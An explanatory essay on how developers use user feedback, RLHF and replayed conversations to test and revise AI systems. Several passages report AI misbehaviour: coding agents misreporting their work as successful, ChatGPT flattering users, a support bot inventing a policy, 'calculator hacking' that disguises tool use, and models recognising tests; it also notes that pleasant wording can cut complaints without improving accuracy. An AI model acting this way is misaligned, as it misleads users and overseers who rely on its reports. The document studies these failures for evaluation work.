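# Using feedback from users and operators to test and revise AI systems

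## What it means to revise an AI system by feedback

User feedback is any reaction to an AI system's output that carries information about how well the system served the person. Explicit feedback is a reaction that someone gives in order to rate or correct the system, such as pressing a thumbs-down button or writing a complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a rating, such as rephrasing the question, keeping or deleting the suggested text, or closing the window and not coming back. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the use of implicit feedback in the code editor Cursor, whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. Its developers trained Tab on which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected, and it handled over 400 million requests a day.

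Developers use records of feedback to check whether a system works and to change it. Here, revising a system means making a change that lasts beyond the conversation in which the feedback was given. A user who tells a chatbot that she meant the Canadian office will often get a better answer in the next turn. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the problem that the model loses this improvement once the correction leaves its context. The next person with the same question then gets the same wrong answer. Extending the improvement to other users takes several steps.

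### One wrong answer, from complaint to release

The chip maker NVIDIA runs a chatbot for its more than 30,000 employees that answers questions about benefits, IT problems, company policies and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has.

A language model called the router assigns each question to one of seven "experts", each with its own documents. The router sent this question to the expert on public holidays instead of the expert on company policies. The holiday expert's documents didn't cover vacation allowances, so the bot replied that it lacked the information to answer, and the employee pressed thumbs-down.

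The system logged each question and answer, the chosen expert, the documents it retrieved and the time each step took. A second database held employees' ratings and any reasons they gave, and a pipeline joined these to the logs. Over three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs. The system handled about 2,000 queries a week, so they rated perhaps one query in twenty.

Interpreting the feedback was harder, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the router, the search, or the model that wrote the final text failed. The team had a language model look for misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which 32 were misrouted. (On these counts, 77% of the flags were false alarms, though Shukla and colleagues report 77% as the rate at which this judge detected routing errors.) They added the 32 corrected examples to 729 others, removed duplicates, trained a much smaller router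 on part of the set and tested it on the rest. The new router sent the vacation question to the policies expert, and the answer opened with the Canadian vacation policy. They advise releasing a new version to a small group first and keeping a quick way to restore the old one. Staff then rate the new version, and the process repeats.

This is a modest success. The new router scored 96%, the same as the old one, so the measured gains were in speed (0.08 seconds instead of 0.26) and cost. Misrouting accounted for only 26 of the 495 complaints, and badly rephrased queries, which the team also worked on, accounted for an estimated 16 more. About nine in ten complaints had other causes, which this round of work did not address.

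Other developers lose information at the same points. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. The rest almost always asked for negative feedback and much less often for positive. When the researchers tested their own design, people disagreed about whether a thumb rating applied to the answer just given or the whole feature.

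Feedback records include the conversation as well as the user's rating. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and detaches it from the user's ID before using it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*

A person or a model then has to decide which users a complaint should apply to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a language model decide which of them should apply to every user with the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is fair, but it doesn't justify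 giving a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta.

### Checking or changing, later or now, and by whom

Validation means using feedback to judge whether a system, or a proposed change to it, works. Adjustment means using feedback to change the system. Either can happen offline, on recorded interactions and without exposing anyone to the new version, or in real time, on current interactions while the system is in service. All four combinations exist:

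- Offline validation: OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has a candidate model write a new one and counts the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often such behaviour would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5. No user has seen the new replies, so the test borrows users' conversations but not their reactions.
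- Real-time validation: before a full release OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs, their side-by-side choices and their usage with those for the current version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure.
- Offline adjustment: NVIDIA's team trained its new router on three months of stored ratings.
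- Real-time adjustment: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, turn users' responses to Cursor's coding model into a training signal, update the model, test it for regressions and put it into service, as often as every five hours.

Who gives the feedback is a separate matter again. Besides the consumers who use a system there are operators, who run or supervise it, and annotators, whom a developer pays to rate its output. All of them can serve either purpose. At Airbnb, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, had 40 human support agents judge an AI's suggested replies while they were serving customers. The agents chose between two drafts, recorded whether they had used one and why, marked which help documents were relevant and named the ones that were missing. Their judgements went into retraining, which is adjustment. The rate at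 which agents adopted the suggestions then rose by 4.5%, and that figure is validation. (The agents gave their feedback during live cases, but the retraining came in batches weeks apart, so the adjustment still counts as offline.)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, used their rankings to train its InstructGPT models, and used their ratings as the main test of the result. Many developers now combine feedback from several sources. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the developers of a production chatbot feed targeted comments from data vendors and in-house specialists into the same pipeline as samples from millions of real user interactions.

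### What a developer can change

Feedback can lead to changes in very different parts of a system. From the quickest to the slowest, they are roughly these:

1. The prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In April 2025 an update left ChatGPT flattering its users. OpenAI edited the prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Going back to the previous model, which began on the Monday, took about 24 hours.
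2. Stored memory, meaning notes on a user or a task that the system keeps and puts back in front of the model later. The vegan correction belongs here, where it affects one person.
3. Routing, meaning which model or component gets which question. A developer can change it with a rule or, as at NVIDIA, by retraining a small router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router under continuous training on signals such as users switching models by hand. Feedback isn't the only reason to touch this part: in December 2025 OpenAI stopped sending free users' harder questions to its reasoning models automatically, a step that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes to expense.
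4. The reward function, meaning the rule that turns reactions into a score for training. Editing it may take minutes, but users notice nothing until a training run has used the new version.
5. The weights, meaning the numbers inside the model that training sets. New ones took five hours at Cursor, weeks at Airbnb under the new scheme, and three months there under the old one.
6. The overall design, meaning which components exist and how they fit together. OpenAI's plan in 2025 to merge GPT-5's separate fast and reasoning models into one was a change of this kind.

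The order holds once the developer knows what to change, but finding that out can take longer than any of the fixes. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three causes outside the model's weights: a lower default for how long the model reasons (introduced on March 4 and reversed on April 7), a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning (March 26 to April 10), and a line in the prompt that capped the length of its replies (April 16 to April 20). The company found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and at first its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

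### Training a language model with a reward

A language model's weights determine the probability of each response it might give. These probabilities are its policy. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, give each one a score, called the reward, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat this many times.

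For some tasks a program can supply it, because code either passes its tests or fails them. For most of what people ask a chatbot there's no such check, and nobody could read and rate every response that training produces. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number, *r*, that fits their choices. The usual assumption, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

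P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is about 73%, and if A leads by 3, about 95%.

Once trained, the reward model rates outputs in place of people. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Their annotators preferred a resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one stage in a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

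A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared. As training changes the policy (the model being trained), it begins to write other kinds of answers, which the old comparisons cover less well. Developers therefore care whether data is on-policy, meaning that the version now in training produced it, or off-policy, meaning that a different version did. Last spring's thumbs-downs, for example, are off-policy for today's model, though they may still be useful. Jackson and colleagues say that keeping data on-policy is a main reason for Composer's five-hour cycle, because they expect staler data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

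Researchers call RLHF "online" when they keep collecting comparisons during training. The term does not refer to adjusting a system in real time, and the comparisons may all come from paid annotators rather than consumers.

### Annotators, users and the unwelcome truth

Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test and had them rank several answers to the same prompt. They acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. Unlike these contractors, a user typically sees one answer, follows no guidelines and gives feedback only if she wants to.

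A user knows what she meant and often finds out whether the answer worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A large model resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. These numbers are rough, because a language model did the scoring and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. It is still plausible that complaints help, since they often contain the fact the model was missing.

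The user also has a stake in what the answer is, which an annotator usually doesn't. If the NVIDIA employee gets a correct answer about his vacation days, but the number is lower than he had hoped, he may well press thumbs-down. He might also thank the bot for a wrong answer that gives him more days.

Users are more likely to complain about a false answer when they dislike it. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025, Cursor's customers asked why they kept getting logged out, and a support bot called "Sam" emailed back that a new login policy was responsible. There was no such policy. Customers complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, before a cofounder publicly admitted the mistake. The article also mentions Air Canada's chatbot, which told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. That answer was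 also false, but a customer who expects a refund has no reason to complain.

Reading the reactions more carefully helps only in part. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a model to ignore sarcasm, silence, hedging and thanks for the effort, and to count only clear verdicts on the result. A customer who writes that the answer about her refund was exactly what she needed has given a clear and sincere verdict. She learns that the answer wasn't what she needed when the refund doesn't arrive, but by then the conversation is over and nobody asks her to rate it again.

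## What a user's reaction reveals about an answer

A customer may thank a bot for a refund that never arrives, and an employee may mark down an answer that gives the correct number of vacation days. A developer who takes either reaction at face value will draw the wrong conclusion about the answer. It is safer to treat reactions as evidence of quality, and they are evidence of errors only if people react differently to right and wrong answers. If users press thumbs-down on 4% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, the developer can't learn anything about errors from the thumbs-downs, however many she collects.

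What a user does after reading an answer depends on whether it was right, whether she could tell, whether she liked it, and whether she bothered to react. The developer mostly wants to know whether the answer was right, but the log contains only the combined effect of all four.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Users notice 40 of the wrong answers and give 4 of those a thumbs-down. They also give a thumbs-down to 9 of the 900 right answers, because they didn't like the truth. The developer sees 13 thumbs-downs, and only 4 of them (31%) are for wrong answers.

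The thumbs-downs still have some value. Users marked down 4% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, so a thumbs-down multiplies the odds of an error by four:

odds after a thumbs-down = odds before × (4% / 1%) = 1/9 × 4 = 4/9

A user's mark raises the probability of an error from 10% to 31%, so a reviewer who reads the 13 marked answers will find errors about three times as fast as one who reads answers at random. But she will find only 4 of the 100 errors. The other 96 are among the 987 unmarked answers, where the error rate is 9.7%, so the absence of a mark barely lowers the probability of an error.

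Things get worse if the developer judges changes to the system by the number of thumbs-downs. Compare three changes she might make:

- She fixes half the errors. Users now mark down 2 of the 50 wrong answers and about 9.5 of the 950 right ones, and the count falls from 13 to 11.5.
- She fixes nothing, but the wrong answers become more convincing, so that users notice 20 of them instead of 40. The count falls to 11.
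- She fixes nothing, but the bot words unwelcome truths so pleasantly that nobody marks them down. The count falls to 4.

Only one of these changes makes the answers more accurate, and it has the smallest effect on the count.

The result depends heavily on how easily users can spot an error. If the bot wrote code that crashed when it was wrong, users might notice 90 of the 100 errors and give 9 of those a thumbs-down. Errors would then account for half of the 18 thumbs-downs. A thumbs-down is therefore stronger evidence of an error in a coding tool than in one that gives legal advice.

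Real users also let many errors pass without comment. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) mentions a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019 that contained 48 known errors and only 11 instances of feedback.

### How the kinds of reaction compare

With explicit feedback, a developer knows roughly what the user meant, but hears only from people who took the trouble, and they aren't a random sample. Implicit feedback comes from nearly everyone, but the developer has to guess what it means. Here is a rough comparison of six common reactions:

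| Reaction | Was the answer right? | Could the user tell? | Did she like it? | Did she bother to react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Some evidence, mixed with liking | Unknown | Some evidence, mixed with correctness | It takes one tap, and most people skip it |
| Complaint | Often names a fault that someone can check | She thinks so, but may be mistaken | Includes personal wishes | Mostly when she still wants something |
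| Edit | Good evidence if she inspected the work | Depends on how closely she looked | Includes taste and changes of mind | Usually, if she needs the result |
| Rephrasing | Suggests that the answer missed the request | Usually, about the request; not about facts | Little evidence | Usually, if she still wants an answer |
| Silence | Almost no evidence | Unknown | Almost no evidence | No |
| Return visit | Little evidence about any one answer | Only if the consequences have appeared | Evidence about the whole product, plus habit | No extra effort needed |

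Designers can make a rating more informative by asking users what it refers to. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and examined the product's feedback features as of May 2023. Clicking thumbs-down opened a window with a text box and checkboxes based on the idea that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. A user who ticks the box for an untrue answer, and is right about the facts, shows that the answer was wrong and not just unwelcome. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used such reports, along with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. They also conclude that the features favour quick comments on performance over discussion between users. A positive reaction with no explanation, such as the "Love" reactions that Meta has used in training, mostly shows that the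 user liked the answer.

A complaint can show which part of an answer went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that she had asked for one word. The method compares the probability of each piece of the answer with and without the objection in view:

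signal = log P(piece, given the question and the objection) − log P(piece, given the question alone)

If the user's objection makes a piece of the answer less likely, that piece gets a negative signal and training discourages it. The model can therefore learn to keep the YES and drop the rest, which it could not learn from a thumbs-down on the whole answer.

However, a complaint doesn't mean that the task failed. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions with coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users of Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts, but a model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering by people who were getting what they wanted. Counting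 every objection as a failure would therefore make the agent look much less successful than rating whole sessions would.

### Why people keep what they have not checked

Edits seem to be better evidence than ratings, because users have a reason to make them whether or not they care about helping the developer. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the version that users saved, and most of the rest was code that users chose not to keep.

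The survival rate was higher in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the saved code, known as vibe coding (65.0%), than in sessions where human and agent wrote the code together (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues say that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines in the vibe-coded work, against 0.15 in the joint work. This fits the second explanation better, although the two kinds of session may also have involved different kinds of project.

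Agents can make their work harder to check by misreporting what they did. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work in the chat. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by saying that something had succeeded when it hadn't. The study covers only the problems that developers noticed and complained about. A developer who believed a false report would have kept the code, and her log would look like a satisfied user's. The study also leaves out developers who fixed the code themselves without complaining.

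Even with a complete record of edits, a developer has to decide how to count them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects to see whether people changed agents' code sooner than code by humans. For the autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 analyses showed that they did when each line counted as an independent observation, but only 3 did after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. For agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method affected the size of the difference but rarely its direction. Likewise, a user who deletes a 500-line file has made one decision, and a developer who counts it as 500 rejections will be much too confident.

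### Rephrasings, silence and return visits

When a user rephrases a question, the answer probably missed what she wanted. She can notice this without knowing the subject. But the second message may also be a new question, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks a chatbot how it works, gets a general answer, and then asks whether he could make one on his own computer. Their model labelled this as feedback on an incomplete answer, while the human annotator labelled it as a new request.

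Models used to detect dissatisfaction also tend to find too much of it. Tang and colleagues had a model extract episodes of pushback from coding sessions, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. One recurring error was flagging an agent's behaviour because it departed from the labelling model's own expectations, even though the developer using the agent had expressed no dissatisfaction. In such cases, whoever is collecting the feedback gets the labelling model's judgments instead of users' opinions.

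Lukewarm replies are hard to read too. A labelling model in *Learning through Discernment* marked about half of the reactions in one collection of chats as unclear. An early version of the paper's own system for reading reactions treated "I guess that'll do" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence, and made the same mistake with warm thanks for a failed attempt. A developer can instruct the system to abstain in such cases, but that leaves fewer reactions to work with. The early version gave a verdict on 66% of the reactions in its test, while a stricter later version gave a verdict on 30% of those in a separate test.

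A user who says nothing may have got what she needed, believed a false answer, or given up. Users who gave up may not appear in the data. Baumann and colleagues report a mean success score of 73.2 for the sessions they captured. They calculate that if they had missed abandoned sessions that deserved a zero, the true mean would be 65.9 with 10% of sessions missing and 51.2 with 30% missing.

Return visits are useful because the user may have found out by then whether the answer worked, but they are also the hardest reaction to trace to a particular answer. A person may come back out of habit, because her employer pays for the product, or because yesterday's answer failed and she wants to try again. An employee who got a correct answer about his vacation days has no reason to return until next year. A fall in return visits can be a sign that something is wrong across the product, but a developer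 can't use it to identify which answers to fix.

### The dispute over feedback in ordinary conversation

Since few people press the feedback buttons, researchers have tried to collect the reactions that users type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued for this in 2024. One of them read 223 conversations with chatbots and found feedback in 77. These contained 101 instances of feedback: 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections that explained the fix, 13 statements that the answer was wrong, and 9 expressions of approval. The researchers think approval was rare because correcting a model helps users get what they want, while thanking it does not.

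They then had a language model search a much larger collection for such feedback, and it found 173,859 instances. The model wasn't very accurate. In the conversations that the researcher had read, it found 58 of the 101 instances and flagged 76 passages that the researcher had not counted. Even so, a human evaluator preferred the models trained on well-received answers to the versions without that training in 69% to 81.5% of cases.

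That result is weaker than it sounds, because almost any chat data would have helped. After training on randomly chosen chats, the largest model beat the untrained version in 64%, 68% or 75% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. After training on the well-received answers, it won in 70%, 72% or 78%. Using feedback to choose the training data therefore added between 3 and 6 percentage points.

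Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, argue, partly from evidence about praise, that such feedback is a noisy signal for training. (They call all of it implicit because nobody asked for it, although a typed complaint is explicit in the sense used so far.) In a collection where many people were testing chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it as encouragement. In a second collection, closer to everyday use, such requests were of higher quality than average. Praise isn't always suspect, then, but a developer who rewards every praised answer will reward some harmful ones.

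In their main experiment, they took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each. For one, it was given the old answer and the complaint, and for the other, only the original question. A reward model then compared the two. The complaint apparently gave no advantage, since the replacement written with it won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original question, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

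Next they trained two small models on the replacements. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, using the complaints to write the replacements raised scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four. One of the models, Vicuna, scored 26.0 on WildBench before training, 28.0 after training on replacements written without the complaints, and 23.4 after training on those written with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. That seems plausible, since a model that learns from the complaint about the pasta recipe may start leaving out the cheese when nobody has asked it to.

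### The reply, and how far it holds

In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the complaints were useful and that the scoring models had failed to detect this. To show this with known errors, they took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model write four faulty versions of each, for 2,000 cases. The model swapped cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. They added 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers, with and without the feedback.

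When feedback explained the fix, the share of damaged answers that the large model repaired rose from 86% to 96%, and the small model's share rose from 49% to 81%. Vaguer feedback helped less. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, added 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Feedback also helped both models with the real complaints, as described earlier.

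A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions in pairs without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, a competent judge should prefer it. Among the real complaints, the large model had 215 such cases, and Gemini chose the revision made with feedback in 34% of them. The small model had 274, and Gemini chose that revision in 54%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model revising without a complaint to work from tends to polish the style, which the judge favors. The second is that the judge tends to overlook the same faults as a reviser of similar ability. The evidence for the second explanation is fairly good. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of damaged answers, it was right in 88% of the cases that it could repair unaided, and in 72% of the cases that it could repair only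 with feedback. In a smaller trial with revisions by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired answer 95% of the time. So the bias varies among judge models, and it seems to be worst when the judge is not much better than the model it is judging. That would be a problem for a company whose newest model is the best one available, because it would have no better model to use as a judge.

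The results on real complaints are less secure, because of the weak agreement already mentioned between the scoring model and human checkers. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers and 0.24 for the real complaints, which had only 63 usable cases.

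Kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree. Tang and colleagues report plain percentages in their own study because kappa drops when nearly all cases fall into one category. If the model and the human each mark half of the cases as solved, a kappa of 0.24 means they agree on 62% of cases. If each marks 90% as solved, the same kappa means they agree on 86%. The scorer passed most of the large model's revisions, so this effect probably lowered kappa somewhat.

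But even a fairly accurate scorer could distort the 34% figure. If it wrongly failed one in ten of the large model's good revisions made without feedback, roughly 70 of the 215 "telling" cases would be false, and in those the judge could reasonably have preferred either answer.

The scoring also favours the revisions made with feedback, because the scorer checks whether a revision does what the complaint asked for, and only one of the two revisers had read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that on real conversations this only approximates solving the problem. The pairwise judge, which hadn't seen the complaint, compared how well the replies would serve someone who asked what this user asked. Sometimes the reply that satisfies the complaint would serve that person less well, and then the judge is right to prefer the other.

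The two papers also used different data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only the complaints that their model had judged relevant to other users, and a human who checked 165 of its decisions found 86% of them correct. Liu and colleagues did not filter theirs, so their replacements catered to personal wishes as well as real faults. Both results could be right, because complaints may be useful after someone has sorted them but harmful to a developer who trains on all of them. The reply tested only revised answers, so it doesn't settle what happens in training. It casts some doubt on the WildBench scores, since those also came from a model judge.

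The finding about judges is better supported, because it also appears with the damaged answers, where the scorer agreed well with humans. In the 205 informative cases there, the judge picked the repaired version of the large model's answer only 55% of the time. A developer who wants to know whether a complaint led to a better answer should therefore not rely on a general comparison by a model that hasn't read the complaint.

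Showing the judge the complaint creates another problem. The feedback on the damaged answers was correct by design, since the model that introduced each fault also wrote the complaint about it, but real users are sometimes wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is false and the model changes it, a judge that checks only whether the revision addressed the complaint will count the new error as a success.

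## Testing a new version on recorded conversations and live users

A developer who has changed a chatbot wants to know whether the new version is better before releasing it to everyone. Her logs contain many user reactions, but only to the old version's answers. She can have the new version answer the old questions and grade its answers without involving users. She can reuse the old reactions, giving the most weight to reactions to answers the new version would often give. Or she can show the new version to some users and compare their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one.

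### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's test on recorded conversations, introduced earlier, goes by the name of Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
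2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind that they do track, a grading model with fixed instructions decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies that do is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

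The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, OpenAI explains, the median error factor of 1.5 means a forecast of 15 or 6.67. This sounds accurate, but a forecast is only useful if it beats an easy guess, and the easiest guess is that the new model will behave like the previous one. Here are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in cases per 100,000 replies:

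| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well on the first two behaviours and worse than the easy guess on the last two. It beat the guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it beat the guess on 8. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but they can't tell in advance which ones they are.

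The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. Across three releases, the two methods could be compared in 13 cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the older method in 7.

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made all the forecasts in the table without seeing the results, but made some of them after the release. The April forecasts at first seemed slightly better than the easy guess, but part of that lead came from a copying error in one of the old rates, and the lead disappeared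 when the team corrected it.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because users start asking different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again in its own recorded conversations. The model and the questions are the same, so any difference between the result and the real rate must come from the simulated environment. The difference between GPT-5.4's results on its own conversations and its results on the previous model's conversations shows the effect of the change in what users ask.

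The environment caused most of the largest errors. A perfect environment would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate the replies, which it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but they have little control over what users will ask next month.

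The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit found it, so the procedure would have caught it before users encountered it. Calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in those releases, so this one success doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

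This approach can miss rare behaviours, and OpenAI puts the limit of what it can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare appears once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million, so developers still need people who deliberately try to trigger such failures.

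Coding agents are harder to replay because one session may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. An unreleased model with access to the real files could do the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' replies. When the second model had little information, a judge that compared a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool replies, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

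Replay also avoids the problem of models recognising purpose-built tests. When asked whether a conversation came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all purpose-built ones.

### What outsiders can do without the logs

OpenAI's conversations are private, so only OpenAI can replay them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute that anyone can use. They had recent OpenAI models generate new responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's participants got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published.

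Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old. But the averages hide large differences between behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others.

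Outside auditors also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model knew that a statement was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor with WildChat can therefore estimate how common a chatbot's ordinary failures are, but would learn little about agents.

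### Why replay leaves out the user

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on Bing's advertising system, give the general condition for replay in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. A developer can replay old data if she knows every step between the thing she changes and the thing she measures. She does with an image classifier, because she can run the new classifier on the old pictures and compare its labels with the correct ones. Deployment Simulation also roughly meets the condition, since its last step is a grader that OpenAI controls.

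A person has to make the final judgment of whether users would like the new version's answers. A judge model can replace that person, but the result then depends on how well the model imitates users.

One remedy is to collect a small number of trustworthy ratings and use them to correct the cheap judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this with 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. With trusted ratings for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly. Without the correction, the judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in none of 50 trials. However, the trusted ratings came from another model, GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can learn to predict an expensive one, but not that it can predict people's ratings.

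### Reusing old reactions

Suppose a support bot answers a question about refunds with one of two stock replies, chosen at random, showing A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Of the 900 users who saw A, 540 liked it. Of the 100 who saw B, 80 liked it. The bot's score is 620 likes from 1,000 users, or 0.62. What would the score be if it showed B 90% of the time?

The developer can give each reaction a weight, which is the probability that the new system would show that reply divided by the probability that the old one did:

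- weight for A = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9
- weight for B = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

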